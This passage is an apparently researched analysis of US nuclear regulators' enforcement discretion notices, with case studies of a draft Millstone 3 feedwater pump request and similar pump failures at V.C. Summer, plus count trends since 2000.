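Unit 3 has three auxiliary feedwater pumps. Two have electric motors, and each can supply at least half the flow that the accident analysis assumes. The third runs on steam and can supply all of it. In a test on 30 December 2025, the steam-driven pump did not reach the required pressure within 90 seconds, which is how long the water already in the steam generators can remove decay heat. Under the specifications, Dominion had 72 hours to restore it, until 12.35 p.m. on 2 January. After that, the reactor had to reach hot standby within 6 hours and hot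 shutdown within the following 12. Dominion wanted 48 more hours at full power.

Criterion 1 required Dominion to explain why it needed a NOED. Dominion had expected to finish within the 72 hours and had crews working around the clock. It estimated from Appendix F that an amendment would take about five days. The completion time and the extension also totaled five days, so even if Dominion had applied on the first day, it might not have received an amendment before the crew finished. Dominion was less convincing on whether it could have avoided the problem. The pump had failed the same test in 2023, when it took 187 seconds. Dominion argued that it could not have foreseen another failure because the pump had passed repeated tests since then.

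For **criterion 2**, which covers the requirement involved, the draft identified the 72-hour limit for one inoperable auxiliary feedwater pump and gave the times when the 72 hours began and would end.

**Criterion 3 covers the cause.** Dominion suspected that foreign material in the oil had disturbed the governor, the device that controls the turbine's speed. It had found no electrical fault and had replaced the governor. By the time of the draft, adjusting the linkage between the new governor and the turbine's steam valve was causing the delay. The two motor-driven pumps have no governors, so they could not have this fault, and both had passed recent tests.

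**Criterion 4 (safety concerns).** The two motor-driven pumps could together remove the decay heat if nothing else failed. Dominion reported a stable grid, no severe weather in the forecast and no other equipment out of service that could affect those pumps.

**Criterion 5: could the crew finish in 48 hours?** Dominion's past experience suggested that the linkage might need as many as five adjustments, and the crew was on the third. The draft allowed time for all five:

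| Start | Work | Hours allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January, 12.35 p.m. | Finish the third adjustment | 8.5 |
| 2 January, 9 p.m. | Fourth adjustment | 14 |
| 3 January, 11 a.m. | Fifth adjustment | 14 |
| 4 January, 1 a.m. | Wait before the official test | 5.5 |
| 4 January, 6.30 a.m. | Test the pump | 6 |

On this schedule, Dominion would declare the pump operable at 12.30 p.m. on 4 January, five minutes before the extension ended. If the third or fourth adjustment worked, the crew would have many hours to spare. If all five were needed, any further delay would force Dominion to shut down the reactor or make another request.

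To reduce the risk (**criterion 6**), Dominion planned to keep work away from the two remaining pumps and the diesel generators, and to postpone work in the switchyard, where the plant connects to the grid. Each shift would review the procedures for losing all AC power or all feedwater. Dominion would also restrict flammable materials and hot work in 13 areas of the plant, including those around the motor-driven pumps.

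**Criterion 7: how much risk would the extension add?** Dominion calculated the risk for five days, a deliberately longer period than the 48 hours it wanted. The same frequencies give the 48-hour figures below:

| | Core damage | Large early release |
|---|---|---|
| Normal frequency per year | 1.78 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.39 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Frequency per year with the pump out | 7.59 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.52 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Added probability over 5 days | 8.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
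| Added probability over 48 hours | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| NRC guide | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |

Both five-day results are well inside the guides, without counting any benefit from the compensatory measures. A separate calculation that assumed stronger winds and rougher seas raised the core damage figure to 1.17 × 10⁻⁷, which is still less than a quarter of the guide. At the frequencies in the table, the pump could have been out of service for about three weeks before the plant reached either guide. The largest contribution came from accidents in which the plant loses all AC power, because the steam-driven pump is then the only one of the three that can run.

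**Criterion 8** requires approval by the plant's safety reviewers and confirmation that a written request will follow within two working days. The plant's Facility Safety Review Committee had approved the request that day, but the draft did not confirm that a written request would follow within the two days.

The numerical case was strong, but the draft did not settle whether Dominion should have prevented the failure. An NRC inspection report published in April, *Millstone Power Station, Units 2 and 3* (Dentel, 2026), raised further doubts about that. It reports that Dominion found no foreign material in the governor and did not analyse the oil to check its theory. Corrosion was another possible cause, and the manufacturer had already found corrosion in the governor that failed in 2023.

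Both governors arrived at the plant in June 2018, and Dominion stored them without oil, contrary to the manufacturer's advice for long-term storage. The one that failed in December 2025 had been in the pump only since April of that year, so some of the successful tests that Dominion cited were of a different governor. The inspectors concluded that Dominion had not fully examined its storage practices after the 2023 failure.

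The NRC recorded a non-cited violation, which involves no fine, of its rules on storing safety equipment. It graded the violation Green, the lowest level of significance. In the test, the pump had missed the 90-second limit but reached full output within the 300 seconds assumed in the plant's risk model. The NRC could have made the same finding even if it had granted a NOED, because a NOED would not have excused how Dominion stored the part.

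The public evidence suggests that Dominion never made the formal request. In her covering email, Ludwig told the NRC that she would let it know by 7 a.m. the next day whether the company needed a meeting. Dentel's report shows that unit 3 then ran at or near full power from January to March, so the reactor did not shut down. NRC inspectors should follow up any NOED, but the report lists no such inspection and does not mention a NOED. Most likely, the crew restored the pump before the 72 hours ended and Dominion dropped the request. Neither document confirms this, and the NRC may have granted a NOED that its inspectors had not yet followed up.

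## What the published notices since 2000 show

The NRC's public list, *NOEDs Issued to Power Reactor Licensees*, includes only formal decisions, so if Dominion dropped its request for Millstone 3, no count of NOEDs will include it. The list starts in January 2000, and each entry gives the plant, a serial number and the date the agency confirmed its decision in writing. The NRC last updated the list on 9 December 2025, so it has no entries for 2026.

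### Counting the entries

The list has 186 entries, but 54 of them, from two days in July 2002, name individual people at the Dresden plant in Illinois. They probably concern personal operator licences, which the current guidance excludes from NOEDs. A count that includes them gives 66 notices for 2002 instead of 12 and makes it look like the busiest year by far. Without them, 132 entries remain:

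| Period | Entries | Average per year | Quietest and busiest years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2003 | 61 | 15.3 | 12 and 20 |
| 2004–2010 | 19 | 2.7 | 1 and 5 |
| 2011–2014 | 28 | 7.0 | 5 and 11 |
| 2015–2019 | 8 | 1.6 | 0 and 2 |
| 2020–2025 | 16 | 2.7 | 1 and 5 |

The number fell unevenly. It dropped from 20 in 2003 to two in 2004, climbed to 11 in 2014 and reached zero in 2019. Of the 17 entries for 2012 and 2014, 13 date from July or August, months that account for only about one entry in seven in the other years. Hot weather may partly explain this. Turkey Point in Florida, for example, needed its 2014 notice because its cooling water was too warm.

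For planning purposes, the NRC expects about four requests a year, each taking a licensee 150 hours, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Renews Paperwork for Nuclear Plant Mercy Rules* (2026), a summary of a federal notice.

The entries are not directly comparable. One entry from 2017 covers all three reactors at Browns Ferry in Alabama, while three entries with the same October 2001 date each cover a different Exelon reactor. The extension of Turkey Point's notice also has a separate entry. Merging the Exelon entries and dropping the extension would leave ten notices in 2001 and ten in 2014, which would hardly change the pattern.

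Until 2018 the NRC numbered its notices by year and office, so gaps in the numbers are a rough way to spot missing entries. Five numbers are absent, two from 2002 and one each from 2003, 2011 and 2012. The gaps could be due to withdrawn requests, clerical errors or notices that the NRC left off the list. The NRC also used some numbers twice. Five extra notices would not change the overall pattern.

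The NRC probably assigned at least 11 notice numbers in 1999, because Cooper's notice of January 2000 has the tenth number in one 1999 series and Point Beach's has the first number in another. Extending the count further back would require the agency's yearly enforcement reports, which go back to fiscal year 1998 in the index *Office of Enforcement Annual Reports*.

### Two denials and one frequent applicant

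The NRC marks two entries in the list as denied, one for unit 1 of the Farley plant in Alabama (July 2012) and one for Wolf Creek in Kansas (October 2013). The other 130 are approvals, including the Turkey Point extension. The list may omit earlier refusals, because its title refers to notices issued and no entry before 2012 is marked as denied.

The NRC refused Wolf Creek's request about an air conditioning unit for safety-related electrical equipment, though it had approved a request about the same unit four months earlier. The NRC's letters of June and October 2013 are both titled *Notice of Enforcement Discretion for Wolf Creek Nuclear Operating Corporation*. Criterion 1 of the current guidance covers such repeat failures.

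Wolf Creek has nine entries, more than any other plant, although it has only one reactor. Catawba, D.C. Cook and Palisades have six each, and Callaway and McGuire have five each. All of Wolf Creek's entries date from 2007 or later. The list has 61 entries for that period and the country had about 100 reactors, so an even spread would have given Wolf Creek fewer than one, and a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

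The same systems come up repeatedly. Wolf Creek Nuclear Operating Corporation's *Request for Notice of Enforcement Discretion from Technical Specification 3.8.1* (2007) and its *Request for Notice of Enforcement Discretion for Technical Specification 3.8.1* (2014) both concern AC power, as do requests from January 2013 and 2020. The NRC's letter of August 2011 and its *Notice of Enforcement Discretion for Wolf Creek Generating Station* (2024) concern auxiliary feedwater.

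The NRC's July 2020 letter to the company helps to explain the repetition. That June, the fan that cools one diesel generator's room failed, which made the generator inoperable and started a 72-hour completion time. Wolf Creek's licence also contained a seven-day limit, but the company did not meet all the conditions for using it. The limit was available only once per operating cycle, for planned maintenance, between 7 September and 5 April, and after recent tests of backup generators at a nearby station.

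The company could have applied for a more useful limit after its January 2013 notice, which also extended the time for a diesel generator. It told the NRC that it had prioritised capital projects and improving the plant's performance instead, and promised to apply once it had the 2020 notice. Over those seven years, its need for NOEDs came partly from unreliable equipment and partly from a licence it had chosen not to change.

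### How much time licensees received and used

The table below covers nine of the 16 notices since 2020, namely the first four and all five from 2024. The details come from NRC letters to the licensees and, for 2024, from the NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report*.

| Plant and year | Equipment | Extra time granted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf Creek, 2020 | Fan for a diesel generator room | 22 hours | Repaired after 14 hours |
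| D.C. Cook 1 and 2, 2021 | One of two immediate feeds from the grid | 48 hours | Repaired after 19 hours |
| Seabrook, 2021 | Cooling tower fan | 5 days | Repaired after 2 days |
| Millstone 3, 2022 | Exhaust fan for a pump area | 72 hours | Repaired after 34 hours |
| Seabrook, 2024 | Reserve transformer | 27 days | Not in the annual report |
| Diablo Canyon 2, 2024 | Fan for a diesel generator room | 24 hours | Not in the annual report |
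| Cooper, 2024 | Switches that help to shut down the reactor when turbine valves close | 7 days | Not in the annual report |
| Wolf Creek, 2024 | Steam-driven auxiliary feedwater pump | 36 hours | Unused, because a second fault led to a shutdown |
| FitzPatrick, 2024 | Device that blocks out-of-sequence control rod movements | One extra startup | Unused |

All four repairs with a known finishing time met the deadline, and the crews used between two-fifths and two-thirds of the extra time. (The Wolf Creek letter dates the 2020 repair to 29 July, which must be a misprint for 29 June because the letter was written four weeks before the July date.) Wolf Creek had asked for 36 hours, but NRC staff pointed out during the call that the company's repair schedule did not support that figure, and the two sides agreed on 22.

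Four of the nine notices involve fans. In at least three of them, the machine that the fan cooled counted as inoperable only because its fan was out of service. Wolf Creek's engineers calculated that the diesel generator could run for seven days without its fan if someone opened a door to let in outside air. At Millstone, the company planned to keep emergency ventilation ready for the affected pumps, according to the NRC's *Reissued* (2022). Some NOEDs therefore cover equipment that would probably have worked in an accident.

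Seabrook's two notices show how much the entries vary. In 2021, a newly installed gearbox for the cooling tower fan vibrated too much in testing, and the seven-day limit was about to expire. The NRC's *Notice of Enforcement Discretion (NOED) for Seabrook Station, Unit No. 1* (2021) describes a five-day notice to cover the time needed to process an emergency amendment. The company applied for the amendment on 25 September, and the fan was working again early the next morning. In 2024, the plant received 27 extra days to replace a transformer, well over the five-day guideline. Each of these notices is one entry on the list, as is Diablo Canyon's 24-hour notice.

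Wolf Creek's 2024 notice never took effect. The company had taken its steam-driven feedwater pump out of service for planned maintenance, and a test then revealed a faulty actuator on the valve that governs the turbine's speed. The NRC approved 36 more hours at 1.05 a.m. on 23 August. Before the ordinary completion time ended at 5 a.m., the crew found another fault in the auxiliary feedwater system that was unrelated to the request and would take a long time to investigate. Operators began the shutdown at 8 a.m. and reached hot standby less than two and a half hours later. The NRC's annual report says that FitzPatrick did not use its notice but does not say the same of Wolf Creek, so the report alone does not reliably show how many notices licensees use.

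The added core damage probabilities calculated in the letters are all below the guide of 5 × 10⁻⁷, though by widely varying margins. Seabrook's figure in 2021 was about 4 × 10⁻⁹ for five days. The highest was 2 × 10⁻⁷ for 48 hours at unit 2 of D.C. Cook in Michigan, according to the NRC's *Notice of Enforcement Discretion for Donald C. Cook Nuclear Plant* (2021). The crew finished the work in 19 hours, so the plant took on about 40 per cent of that risk. NRC analysts checked both Wolf Creek requests themselves and got results consistent with the company's.

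Four of the five letters justify the decision by calling the shutdown or transient unnecessary. The letters support the conclusion that continuing to run added little risk, but none gives a figure for the risk of shutting down, so the comparison between the two rests on judgement.

### Why the number fell

The average fell by 83 per cent between 2000–2003 and 2020–2025. Reactor closures can explain little of this, because the number of licensed reactors in the United States fell by only 9 per cent, from 104 in the early 2000s to about 95 now.

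RICTs arrived too late to explain the main drop. The NRC accepted the method in 2007, three years after the count had fallen to two. Susquehanna in Pennsylvania has had no entry since October 2002, but its licensee did not apply to use RICTs until April 2021, according to the NRC's *Susquehanna Steam Electric Station, Units 1 and 2*. South Texas fits the theory better. It became the first plant to adopt RICTs in 2007, and it had four entries up to December 2006 and none since. Yet the average site has had only about one entry since then, so the lack of entries at one site is weak evidence.

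RICTs may still be reducing the number of notices. None of the five letters mentions one, which suggests the licensees were working to fixed limits. But the yearly average was slightly higher in 2020–2025, when many plants had adopted RICTs, than in 2015–2019, when few had. With so few notices, that increase could easily be due to chance, and nobody knows how many requests there would have been without RICTs.

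Longer fixed limits help only if the repair fits within them. Fermi 2 in Michigan already had seven days to repair a broken diesel generator in 2001, and its licensee still needed more time (NRC, *Notice of Enforcement Discretion for Detroit Edison Company Regarding Fermi 2*, 2001). Other changes to the specifications match the timing of the drop more closely. Between 2001 and 2003, the NRC made two amendments available to licensees. One allowed longer delays after a missed test, and the other let a plant change mode with some equipment out of service after a risk assessment. Both removed situations in which a licensee might otherwise have asked for a NOED. Someone would have to read the letters to find out how many of the 61 early notices arose from such situations.

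The serial numbers also suggest that NRC practice changed. Four of the number series match the agency's regional offices. A fifth, numbered 6, includes plants from every region and presumably belonged to headquarters. It accounts for 23 of the 61 entries in 2000–2003 and one in 2004, then ends. If headquarters stopped issuing a type of notice it had often used, that would explain the loss of over a third of the early total. But it would not explain the peak, because notices in the regional series rose from five in 2000 to 16 in 2003 before they also fell sharply.

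The effect of stricter guidance is harder to see in the figures. The NRC issued a new procedure in 2013, and the busiest year since 2003 followed. The letter on Millstone cites an October 2019 edition of Appendix F, and the average has risen slightly since then. The guidance may have discouraged weak requests, but neither date coincides with a clear fall.

Better maintenance probably contributed to the decline over 25 years, since fewer breakdowns would mean fewer requests. But maintenance does not improve fast enough across a hundred reactors to explain a drop from 20 notices to two in a single year. The types of equipment involved have not changed much. The NRC's *Notice of Enforcement Discretion for Indiana Michigan Power Company Regarding D.C. Cook* (2003) concerns an auxiliary feedwater pump, as Wolf Creek's notice did in 2024. The early drop most likely came from changes in licences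 and in NRC practice. Apart from the cluster in 2014, the later rises and falls involve so few notices that they need no particular explanation.

### Requests that leave no entry

The NRC issued only two denials in 132 decisions, but weak requests tend to drop out before it makes a formal decision, so the low number doesn't show that the NRC approves almost anything.

NRC staff often know about a problem long before the formal call. At D.C. Cook, the resident inspector heard of a possible request about an hour after the fault, and the call came two and a half days later. At Wolf Creek in 2024, the inspector had nine hours' warning. During that time, a licensee can learn which questions the staff will ask and whether it can answer them. If it cannot, it has good reason to shut down or find another repair rather than put a refusal on the public record. The formal stage is correspondingly short.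 In the five cases with letters, approval came between about one hour and five and a half hours after the first formal call began, and at Millstone it came 33 minutes before the deadline.

Other potential requests are dropped or never made for harmless reasons. A crew may finish early, as Dominion's probably did, and some licensees may never call because they know they cannot meet the criteria. A meaningful approval rate would have to include all of these cases, but the NRC does not publish a count of informal approaches. Mann's tally of 52 immediate shutdowns in about ten years does show, however, that many plants that reached their limits did not get extra time.

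Wolf Creek's 2020 call also shows that staff can push back on a request without refusing it. The company got 14 hours less than it had requested, but the list records only an approval.

### What the counts leave out about safety

A plant can have serious equipment trouble without appearing on the list. The NRC sent inspectors to D.C. Cook for a special inspection after its diesel generators failed four times in two years (NRC, 2024). The plant had made prompt repairs each time, and it has no entry from 2022 to 2024. South Texas has had no entry since 2006, but the NRC issued it a White finding in January 2025, saying its licensee had not shown that preventive maintenance was keeping a unit 2 circuit breaker reliable.

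Hope Creek in New Jersey has an entry for 5 February 2025. *NRC begins special inspection at Hope Creek* (Nuclear News, 2025) reports that operators declared a diesel generator inoperable on 20 February after finding water in its lubricating oil, and that a similar problem had occurred on 31 January. The second failure led to a special inspection but no second entry.

Each notice adds one to the count, and readers cannot tell from its entry whether the licensee was at fault. The NRC's *2026 Reactor Actions* (2026) lists a White finding for poor maintenance of a feedwater pump at V.C. Summer in South Carolina, which followed the November 2025 notice there. The NRC's *Notice of Enforcement Discretion (NOED) for Sequoyah Nuclear Plant, Unit 1* (2022) concerned emergency core cooling at the Tennessee plant. Inspectors found no violation of more than minor significance there that quarter, but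 they left open a question about a charging pump that could not maintain the water level in the reactor's pressuriser (NRC inspection report).

The absence of accidents is no better as a measure, because a clean record would be likely even if the risk estimates were badly wrong. No US reactor has suffered core damage since the list began. If each of the 130 approvals had added the full guide value of 5 × 10⁻⁷ to the probability of core damage, the total would be 6.5 × 10⁻⁵, or about one chance in 15,000 over a quarter of a century. If the calculations had understated the risk a thousandfold, the odds would still have been about 15 to 1 against a single accident.

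## Cases in which a plant was given more time

Inspection reports from the months after a notice sometimes show whether the licensee understood the fault when it asked for more time and whether the repair lasted, which a list of notices cannot show. They are most revealing for Millstone 3 in Connecticut and V.C. Summer in South Carolina, two plants owned by Dominion where the same kind of pump failed in much the same way. Turkey Point in Florida needed more time because its cooling water was hot, and Palo Verde in Arizona needed it because a diesel generator was too badly damaged to repair quickly.

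The steam-driven backup feedwater pump failed at Millstone and V.C. Summer. This pump can work with direct current alone, which batteries can supply, according to *Millstone Unit 3 Reactor’s AFW Near-Miss (to be continued)*, a blog post from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group.

When the pump starts, its steam valve is wide open. As the turbine gains speed, a governor partly closes the valve through a linkage of levers and bearings. If the linkage sticks, the turbine keeps accelerating until a safety device cuts off the steam. This overspeed trip protects the turbine but leaves the plant without the pump.

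### Millstone 3: three trips and a wrong part

At 1.50 p.m. on 23 January 2014, Millstone 3's steam-driven pump tripped on overspeed during a planned test, its third such trip in under three months. The plant's operator, Dominion, had 72 hours to restore the pump or it would have to start shutting down the reactor.

The crew found that a joint in the linkage was the wrong way round and corrected it. They also replaced the governor and a worn bearing but could not complete the required tests before the 72-hour deadline. At 9 a.m. on 26 January, less than five hours before that deadline, Dominion asked the NRC for another 72 hours.

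The NRC granted Dominion 36 more hours at 12.44 p.m., according to the *Notice of Enforcement Discretion for Dominion Nuclear Connecticut, Inc* (2014). NRC staff concluded that obeying the time limit would cause an unnecessary shutdown or cut in power, with no corresponding benefit to health and safety. Dominion had estimated the added probability of core damage at 3.0 × 10⁻⁸, about one-seventeenth of the guideline value of 5 × 10⁻⁷, and NRC analysts confirmed the calculation.

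Dominion took several compensatory measures before the extension began, and NRC inspectors checked them:

- An operator stayed at the station blackout diesel generator, a backup for use if the plant loses all other AC power.
- Dominion planned no maintenance in the switchyard or on safety-related equipment.
- Staff protected the motor-driven auxiliary feedwater pumps and the main feedwater system from disturbance.
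- The plant took extra precautions against fire.

The crew finished testing and declared the pump operable at 5.05 a.m. on 27 January, having used about 15 of the 36 hours. Although the pump failed more than once, Dominion and the NRC agreed that the licence needed no amendment, because the breach of the limit was a one-off.

On 30 January, the day the NRC signed its letter confirming the NOED, Dominion found that the linkage contained the wrong type of bearing. The correct bearing has an aluminium-bronze insert that keeps it moving freely. The supplier, Dresser-Rand, had shipped ten bearings without the insert in 2006, and it acknowledged that they would seize after long use without lubrication. Dominion took the pump out of service again on 3 February and fitted the correct bearing.

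NRC inspectors reconstructed the history in the NRC's *Millstone Power Station* (2014), a special inspection report. (They give the length of the NOED as 48 hours, but the expiry time in the original letter matches 36.)

| Date | What happened | Dominion's explanation or response |
|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | After maintenance, the pump's speed oscillated, and it missed the required pressure in a full-flow test | Blamed an unstable governor but judged the pump operable |
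| 9 August 2013 | The pump worked after a reactor shutdown, then oscillated at low flow | Found the bearing out of position and replaced it |
| 4 November 2013 | Overspeed trip | Blamed water in the steam lines and began weekly tests |
| 18 December 2013 | Overspeed trip | Blamed water in one steam line |
| 23 January 2014 | Overspeed trip, despite measures to keep water out | Blamed too little force reaching the steam valve |
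| 30 January 2014 | Dominion identified the wrong bearing | Replaced it on 3 February |

Dominion had several earlier clues. On 5 December, staff reported that the valve and linkage were moving in steps instead of smoothly, and a week later they reported rust-coloured residue on the linkage. On 19 December, the day after the second trip, an equipment operator reported that the bearing dragged and did not rotate. Dominion closed that report without further action.

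Its engineers also kept revising their written case that the pump was operable. In early versions, they ruled out a sticking valve or linkage because the turbine had run satisfactorily, but they still called for more frequent tests to check that the valve was not sticking. In February 2014, another engineering study concluded that water in the steam lines was normal for the plant and did not stop the pump from working.

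The NRC had warned licensees in 2010 that repeated failures of these pumps could mean the root cause remained uncorrected. Dominion analyzed the trips and concluded that the events in the warning did not specifically apply to Millstone, but the inspectors disagreed.

### Did Dominion understand the cause?

One item on the NRC's checklist at the time was whether the licensee had shown that it "fully understands the cause of the situation". The special inspection team concluded that Dominion's information was complete and accurate when it made the request, but that in hindsight Dominion had not fully understood the direct cause. The team also noted that NOEDs are not meant for troubleshooting.

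Taken literally, the checklist requirement was not met. Dominion's most probable cause was that too little force was reaching the valve through the linkage, which described the symptom fairly well but did not explain why the force was too low. The crew had also corrected the joint and replaced the governor and the bearing before the final tests, so a successful start could show that the pump worked that day, but not which change had helped or whether the original fault was still there.

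NRC staff had reasons to be sceptical on 26 January. Dominion had already blamed water twice, and the pump had tripped again after the company dealt with the water. Dominion's records also contained three reports from December that pointed to the linkage. The staff would have found these if they had asked for every recent report on the pump, though they had less than five hours to review them before the deadline.

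There was still a reasonable case for granting the time. The motor-driven pumps could not have the same fault, and a shutdown would have relied on the system that was short of a pump. The crew had finished its repairs and mainly needed to test them. Dominion's explanation would have been at least arguable under the current guidance, under which a likely cause is enough.

Most of the risk came from the months before the NOED. The inspectors considered 11 August 2013 the first reasonable opportunity to identify the wrong bearing, which stayed in use until 3 February 2014, 176 days later. They estimated that the pump's poor reliability had raised the core damage frequency by an amount in the middle to upper part of the 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁵ per year range. That is more than a hundred times the added probability that Dominion calculated for the NOED.

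The main contribution to the risk came from fires severe enough to force operators out of the control room. The plant's emergency procedures for such a fire relied on the steam-driven pump alone to supply the steam generators with water. The fire precautions taken during the NOED therefore addressed an important risk, but they came months after the pump had become unreliable.

The inspectors also concluded that the pump had been broken or unreliable for more than 72 hours before Dominion asked for discretion. Dominion had therefore already exceeded the limit it asked the NRC not to enforce. Current guidance rules out a NOED in that situation, but staff can apply the exclusion only to violations they know about.

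In August 2014, the NRC proposed a White finding because Dominion had not promptly identified and corrected the fault. The agency made the finding final on 21 October, according to The Day's *NRC closes out safety finding at Millstone Unit 3*. The inspectors included Dominion's poor understanding of the cause in the main violation rather than issuing a separate finding about the NOED. As the procedure is meant to ensure, the NOED did not protect Dominion from enforcement over the underlying fault.

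The pump's problems continued after the finding. In September 2014 the NRC sent a second special inspection team. Dominion's spokesman called the new problem "completely different" from the earlier one, according to The Day's *NRC investigating Millstone Unit 3* (2014). The NRC closed the White finding effective 1 July 2015, after inspectors found only minor weaknesses in the corrective actions. The pump failed another test in February 2016, according to The Day's *Problem safety pump at Millstone draws scrutiny* (2016). Its test failure in December 2025 led to the draft request of January 2026.

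### V.C. Summer: one notice and two White findings

V.C. Summer's steam-driven emergency feedwater pump failed tests in August and November 2025, and each failure led to a White finding. Only the November failure fits the dates of the notice of enforcement discretion (NOED).

The NRC lists a notice of enforcement discretion (NOED) for the plant, dated 19 November 2025. The listing doesn't name the equipment, but the notice very probably covered the pump. The pump tripped at 1.43 a.m. on 12 November and returned to service on 16 November, according to Dominion Energy's *Response to Apparent Violation*, a May 2026 letter to the NRC. If the plant had the usual 72-hour limit, the completion time ended early on 15 November, before the pump was back in service. The NRC normally confirms a NOED in writing a few days after granting it, which would explain the notice's later date.

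On that assumption, the crew needed about 38 hours beyond the ordinary limit. The list does not give the time requested or granted, or the compensatory measures. Dominion's record of the repair does show how the crew would have used the extra time. The table covers the main attempts to start the pump at its normal speed of 4,500 revolutions per minute (rpm):

| Hours after the first trip | Work since the previous start in the table | Result |
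|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | Tripped |
| 17 | None | Tripped at about 5,060 rpm |
| 56 | Smoothed the worn surfaces of the linkage | Ran, after nearly tripping |
| 58 | None | Tripped |
| 64 | None | Tripped |
| 69 | Adjusted the governor | Ran |
| 87 | Replaced the governor | Ran |
| 107 | Rebuilt the linkage with new parts | Ran |
| 110 | None | Ran |

The pump started at 56 hours, but it had run less than an hour earlier, so the governor's oil was still warm and thin, which probably helped the governor respond. An official test requires a two-hour wait so that a recent run does not improve the result. After that wait, the pump tripped again. Such waits use up the completion time, but without this one the crew might have returned a faulty pump to service.

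The pump started successfully after the required wait, 69 hours into a 72-hour limit, but its speed was unsteady when the crew ran it more slowly. Dominion therefore replaced the governor and then rebuilt the linkage. If the NOED covered this work, the extra time let the crew continue the repair instead of relying on one good start. However, the crew was still investigating the fault near the deadline, and NOEDs are not supposed to provide time for troubleshooting.

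### What the inspectors found later

The March 2026 White finding was about the August trip, which happened during a test three months before the NOED. The overspeed device cut off the steam even though the turbine was running at normal speed. Two parts of the device should have overlapped by at least 0.030 inches, but wear had reduced the overlap to 0.011 inches, according to *Virgil C. Summer*, an NRC inspection report from December 2025.

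The plant had rebuilt the device in 2006 after a similar failure and then tested it at every refuelling outage without inspecting it for wear. When staff reviewed a 2014 NRC warning about these devices, they correctly noted that the maintenance manual contained suitable instructions, but they did not notice that nobody had scheduled the work.

Staff missed another warning in March 2025, when the device tripped during a test after a governor replacement. They gave the event too low a significance level, so nobody did the evaluation that might have found the cause. Dominion has since started to revise its procedure so that staff judge a fault by the condition of the component, even if the equipment is already out of service for maintenance. The NRC's *Virgil C. Summer Nuclear Plant* (2026) records this change and closes the first White finding.

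The second White finding concerns the failure in November. The overspeed device worked properly, but the governor linkage was sticking. Dominion found worn and misaligned parts, and some parts, such as washers, had not been installed correctly. The NRC finalized the finding on 29 June 2026 because the plant had neglected preventive maintenance on the linkage since 2017, according to a Nuclear News article quoted in the forum post *NRC issues white safety finding to V.C. Summer* (Marlin, 2026).

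Dominion accepted that it had not scheduled suitable maintenance, but argued that the finding should be Green. The pump sends about 300 gallons a minute back to its storage tank in a test, but would send about 630 gallons a minute to the steam generators in an emergency. The heavier load slows the turbine's acceleration and makes its speed easier for the governor to control. Dominion's consultants calculated that the turbine would have peaked about 400 rpm below the trip speed in an emergency. The pump had supplied the steam generators successfully on 14 October, and nobody had worked on it between then and the November test.

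This is a serious argument, because a pump can fail a demanding test and still do its job. But the calculation assumed that the sticking valve would move in an emergency as it had in the test. The NRC had questioned whether anyone could predict how the linkage would stick early in the valve's movement. Dominion replied that two starts before any repairs had produced very similar pressure readings. Two starts are limited evidence about friction. The surviving data from October were recorded only every ten seconds, too infrequently to show how close the turbine had come to tripping. The NRC kept the finding at White.

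The August finding therefore concerns a different failure from the one that led to the NOED, though both came from gaps in the maintenance of the same pump. The November finding probably concerns the failure that led to the NOED. It also raises doubts about whether the request met criterion 1, which requires that the licensee could not reasonably have avoided the situation, because Dominion could have scheduled work on the linkage at any time in the previous eight years. The staff who decide on a NOED have only hours to judge whether the situation was avoidable, while the inspection that led to the finding lasted from November to March.

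### Turkey Point: hot water and no part to replace

Turkey Point units 3 and 4 draw cooling water for their safety equipment from a large network of open canals. In July 2014, the water approached the 100°F (38°C) limit in the plant's technical specifications. The licensee, Florida Power & Light, had no failed component to repair and could not say when the weather would cool the canals.

The NRC confirmed a NOED for both reactors on 23 July and an extension on 31 July. In August it amended the licences to raise the limit to 104°F (40°C). The discretion therefore covered the time until the licences were changed, whereas at Millstone it covered the time needed to finish a repair.

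Several of the usual criteria fit such a case poorly. A licensee can normally give a repair schedule, but here it could plan only for the NRC's decision on an amendment. The usual risk calculation compares the plant with and without a particular component, but warm water leaves every pump running and reduces how much heat each heat exchanger can remove. Because it affects all the trains at both reactors at once, protecting a redundant train does not help much. It helps more to keep the heat exchangers clean and reduce the heat they must remove.

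If a limit is raised just as a plant reaches it, people may object that it was never firm. Whether they are right depends on the engineering analysis. If the safety equipment can still remove enough heat at 104°F, the old limit included unused margin, and shutting down at 101°F would achieve little. An amendment is a better way to settle this than a series of NOEDs, because it requires the NRC to review the new limit itself. Repeated NOEDs would leave the old limit in the licence while the plant kept exceeding it.

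### Palo Verde 3: from 10 days to 62

In December 2016, one of the two emergency diesel generators at Palo Verde 3 failed during a test. The damage was too severe to repair within the 10-day completion time. The NRC let the reactor keep running by extending that time to 21 days with an emergency amendment, and then to 62 days with another in January 2017.

This was far longer than the extensions NOEDs usually provide and more than twice the 30-day maximum for a RICT. Because the NRC changed the licence, the plant remained in compliance, and the NRC's list of NOEDs has no entry for Palo Verde in 2016 or 2017. Anyone who used that list to measure how much extra time plants receive would miss one of the longest extensions.

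The case for an amendment is that a rebuild lasting weeks gives the NRC time for a fuller review than it can do during a telephone call. The licensee can also bring in temporary generators and postpone other work. However, the public had no prior notice, and the plant would have only one of its two permanent emergency generators for two months, which is a long time to run without the usual protection against one further failure.

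At the hypothetical plant with two diesel generators, 62 days with one out of service adds about 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ to the probability of core damage if the other is known to be sound. If the two may share a fault, it adds about 2 × 10⁻⁵, twice the guideline for a one-time extension with effective compensatory measures. These are not Palo Verde's figures, but they show why the cause of the first failure matters more to such a decision as the extension gets longer.

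### What cases can and cannot establish

At Millstone, one safeguard failed and a later one caught the error. NRC staff accepted an incomplete diagnosis, which a successful test seemed to confirm, and Dominion found the wrong bearing only after the notice of enforcement discretion (NOED) had ended. The follow-up inspection traced the fault to the previous year. The V.C. Summer case shows that equipment can pass routine tests for years while nobody maintains the part that eventually fails.

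These cases cannot show how often licensees misdiagnose a fault. They are documented in detail partly because something went wrong, and the two best-documented ones involve the same owner and the same type of pump. An estimate would require comparing the cause given in every NOED request with what inspectors and engineers found afterwards, including the cases in which the first diagnosis was right.

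## Reviews, critics and discretion granted to many plants at once

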